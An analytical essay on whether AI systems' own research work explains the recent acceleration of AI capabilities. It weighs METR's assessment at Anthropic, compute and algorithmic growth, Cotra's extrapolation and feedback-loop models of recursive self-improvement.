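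The agents in this test also worked alone, and few AI researchers would use them that way. METR expects that, in theory, a person who knows when to call on an agent will beat either one alone, though in some of its earlier studies people with AI did worse than people without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial, run in November, of a way to measure such teams on a single task. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI to help, so the 1.8 is the advantage of the newer model over the older one, and METR would need a group working without AI to learn how much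 the models speed people up in total.

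## Whether AI's own research work explains the acceleration

Several different causes can shorten the doubling time of task horizons by the same amount. AI companies improve their models by training them with more computing power and by finding algorithms that need less of it to reach the same ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that algorithms for pretraining, the first stage of training, have become about three times as efficient each year. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold in a year.

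Doubling that pace means fitting two years of 12-fold growth into one, or 144-fold growth a year. The company could reach that rate by multiplying its training compute by 48 each year instead of 4, or by multiplying its algorithms' efficiency by 36 each year instead of 3. A chart of time horizons would bend the same way in either case.

Better algorithms, too, can come from more researchers, more compute for experiments, a new training method, or AI doing part of the work. The money for people and experiments has been growing faster each year. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers pay more for better AI, so higher spending can itself be an indirect effect of AI progress.

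There are also two accelerations to explain. The first is in the horizon series, where Epoch AI estimates a 40% speed-up in October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The second, in Anthropic's internal index, began around October 2025 and is the only one with direct evidence that AI's research work matters.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They published their report on November 5. Mowshowitz quotes its list of the evidence they saw, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

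The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment is less precise than this interval, and the team would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's own figures, so it could check whether compute growth sped up when the scores did. Training compute that keeps growing at its old rate can still contribute to progress, but it can't explain why progress sped up. This finding doesn't cover the compute Anthropic uses for experiments or for running AI agents.

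Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that AI supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's speed, from 1 to 1.9 times its earlier pace. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI's share grew over time. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

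Other evidence fits that order of events. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic attributed the model's jump in ability to human efforts. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that an AI leads a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction, with human oversight. Work led by AI was therefore too rare to have started an acceleration in October 2025, though AI assistance might have helped. Anthropic's staff told METR that, a year later, assistance was still the main way AI sped up their research.

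People who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and the whole company does not speed up as much as individuals do. METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

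Counts of code are hard to interpret as well. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that researchers' effective output had therefore more than doubled. If output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, for instance, eight times as much code doubles output. His argument depends on a line of code still being worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

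### What the unreleased models added

METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Three of them, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report, finished training between July and October 2026. The newest models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 times to 1.9, but they matter more as evidence of the trend's shape.

Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubled in October 2025. By April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best model would be 7.5 points above the old trend line. A single jump of 7.5 points in April would produce the same result. By October 2026, the best model would be 15 points above the old line if the pace had doubled, but still 7.5 above it after a single jump. Telling a jump from a lasting change of pace therefore requires models from late in the year, and Anthropic had not released its newest ones.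 This is why Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump.

This evidence could not have come from METR's public series, which had no new point between May and November and leaves out unreleased models. The series also shows a slower pace. By the rule of thumb that five index points double the 80% horizon, 15 points a year implies a doubling time of four months, and 1.9 times that pace implies about two months, compared with 3.6 months in the November report on public models. The two-month and 3.6-month figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first describes a single company while the second describes the best public models from any company, and Anthropic's index may be on a different scale from Epoch's.

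### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, which depended on redacted material, and disclose that dependence. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the missing parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

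Outsiders can therefore read the 1.9 and its confidence interval, but they can't work out the 80% for themselves. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Even the missing pages might not settle the matter. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report's opening, includes METR's statement that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

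Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and risk showing others how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would release a report with its own analysis in the following weeks. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that says it will soon be progressing twice as fast because of AI.

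There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment here. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it didn't simply find what it was looking for. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But even people who have seen the evidence find it ambiguous, and METR's independence can't make up for that.

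### Cotra's extrapolation

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and when automated research is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has, and she argues that the consequences are larger than a doubling suggests:

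1. Algorithms have to supply the whole gain. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

2. Researchers are only one input to better algorithms, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labor. Progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

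3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labor just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, AI must be speeding up researchers about tenfold.

4. The speed-up compounds. Better models make researchers faster still, which brings the next models sooner. If this continues, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A tenfold speed-up of this kind achieves more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much useful work done as one. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day.

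The figure of ten depends on the size and cause of the acceleration. The table applies her first two steps to other values within METR's range, assuming that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally to progress.

| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Labor speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 3.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 6 times |
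| 3 times | 80% | 18 times |

The second step is also uncertain. If labor accounted for two thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, a threefold gain would need about five times as much labor instead of nine. If it accounted for one third, the gain would need 27 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody knows the right formula, because it depends on how human and AI researchers differ.

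Cotra points out that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. But her calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so its result can't be evidence that AI did. The staff reports are a separate check, but METR gives them very little weight.

The date depends most on the fourth step. Suppose Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace, and its pace doubles again each time it makes a certain amount of further progress. The table gives that amount as the number of years it would have taken at the old pace.

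| Progress needed to double the pace | First doubling takes | Second | Third | Time until the pace becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | 1 year |
| 2 years | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2 years |
| 4 years | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 4 years |

A single doubling of pace over the past year can't show which row is right, or that the pace will double again. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it isn't confident about this.

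### Catching up and spending more

Naam accepts that Anthropic's public models have improved faster, but argues that much of this came from catching up with the leaders. If a company starts a year behind a frontier that rises by 15 points a year, and catches up within a year, it gains 30 points in that year, so its pace doubles while the frontier's stays the same. METR similarly warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

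Once a company takes the lead, catching up can't explain its fast growth for long. Mythos Preview already had the longest horizon on METR's chart in May 2026, and the models Anthropic finished from July onward raised the estimated speed-up. This suggests that catching up contributed more to the early part of the acceleration than to the later. METR concluded much the same about other causes besides AI.

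The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another explanation, which Naam summarizes. Companies have been increasing their spending and other inputs faster than before, and this seems to account for much of the speed-up, though Imas and Garicano don't settle how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection, because companies also spend on staff, experiments, data and AI agents.

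Spending on agents is especially hard to classify. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company's research speeds up because it runs far more agents, an economist can count this as a larger input, while METR can count it as AI's contribution. Both would be right about the past, but their forecasts would differ. A company that has raised the agents' share of its compute from 0.1% to 10% can't multiply that share by 100 again, so further acceleration would have to come from better agents or more total compute.

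### Feedback that doesn't sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September whether the feedback from AI to AI research was strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

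Each factor measures how strongly a proportional change in one quantity affects the next. For the first, they compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so this factor is about 1. For the third, they use 6.5, from estimates based on Epoch's index, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second factor must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra index point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

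The paper estimates from AI engineers' reported gains that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.59, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration.

A loop of this strength can still make progress much faster. Each improvement leads to another 0.59 times as large, so the second follow-on improvement is 0.35 times the size of the original, and so on. The total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times the original improvement. If the outside inputs kept growing at their old rates and the three factors stayed the same, progress would speed up to about 2.4 times its old pace and stay there. That is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AI could therefore be responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration without starting the runaway growth in Cotra's fourth step.

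This doesn't make a runaway process unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and say that the effect of capability on research has been rising. Their paper is also older than METR's assessment, which used newer models and internal data. If the 9% rose to 15%, the loop would cross the threshold.

Even then, the acceleration might not last. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others, and some parts have little room left to improve. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Progress could also accelerate only on tasks that are easy to check. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that its finding might apply only to well-specified tasks, not messier ones.

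*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which also models this feedback, concludes that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration. This makes the pace of progress a poor guide to its cause. Companies that share improvements can also together produce a self-amplifying process that none of them could produce alone.

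### Observations that would separate the causes

| Observation | What it would help to show | Can a horizon series supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doubling time keeps falling or settles | Strengthening feedback, or a limited gain | Yes, with enough new models and long enough tasks |
| Whether the whole frontier speeds up or only one company | Whether the company was catching up | Yes, for public models |
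| Whether reasoning models follow a trend line of their own | The effect of a new training method | Partly |
| Growth in staff, experiments and spending on agents | The effect of rising inputs | No |
| Research output with better AI but the same people and compute | AI's own contribution | No |

The first row is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, but a falling doubling time would still be ambiguous if spending were also growing faster. For the third row, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves, including one that gives reasoning models a line with its own level and slope. A separate line would support the idea that the training method mattered, though AI may have helped to develop that method.

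Most of the data for the last two rows is available only to the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They think companies could share these measures, which reveal less about how to speed up AI progress than the details McCandlish wants to protect. To measure AI's contribution, the paper recommends a randomized trial of how much more productive researchers become with more capable AI. METR's small trial with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 is a step in that direction, but it covered one eight-hour task rather than the months of work behind a new model.
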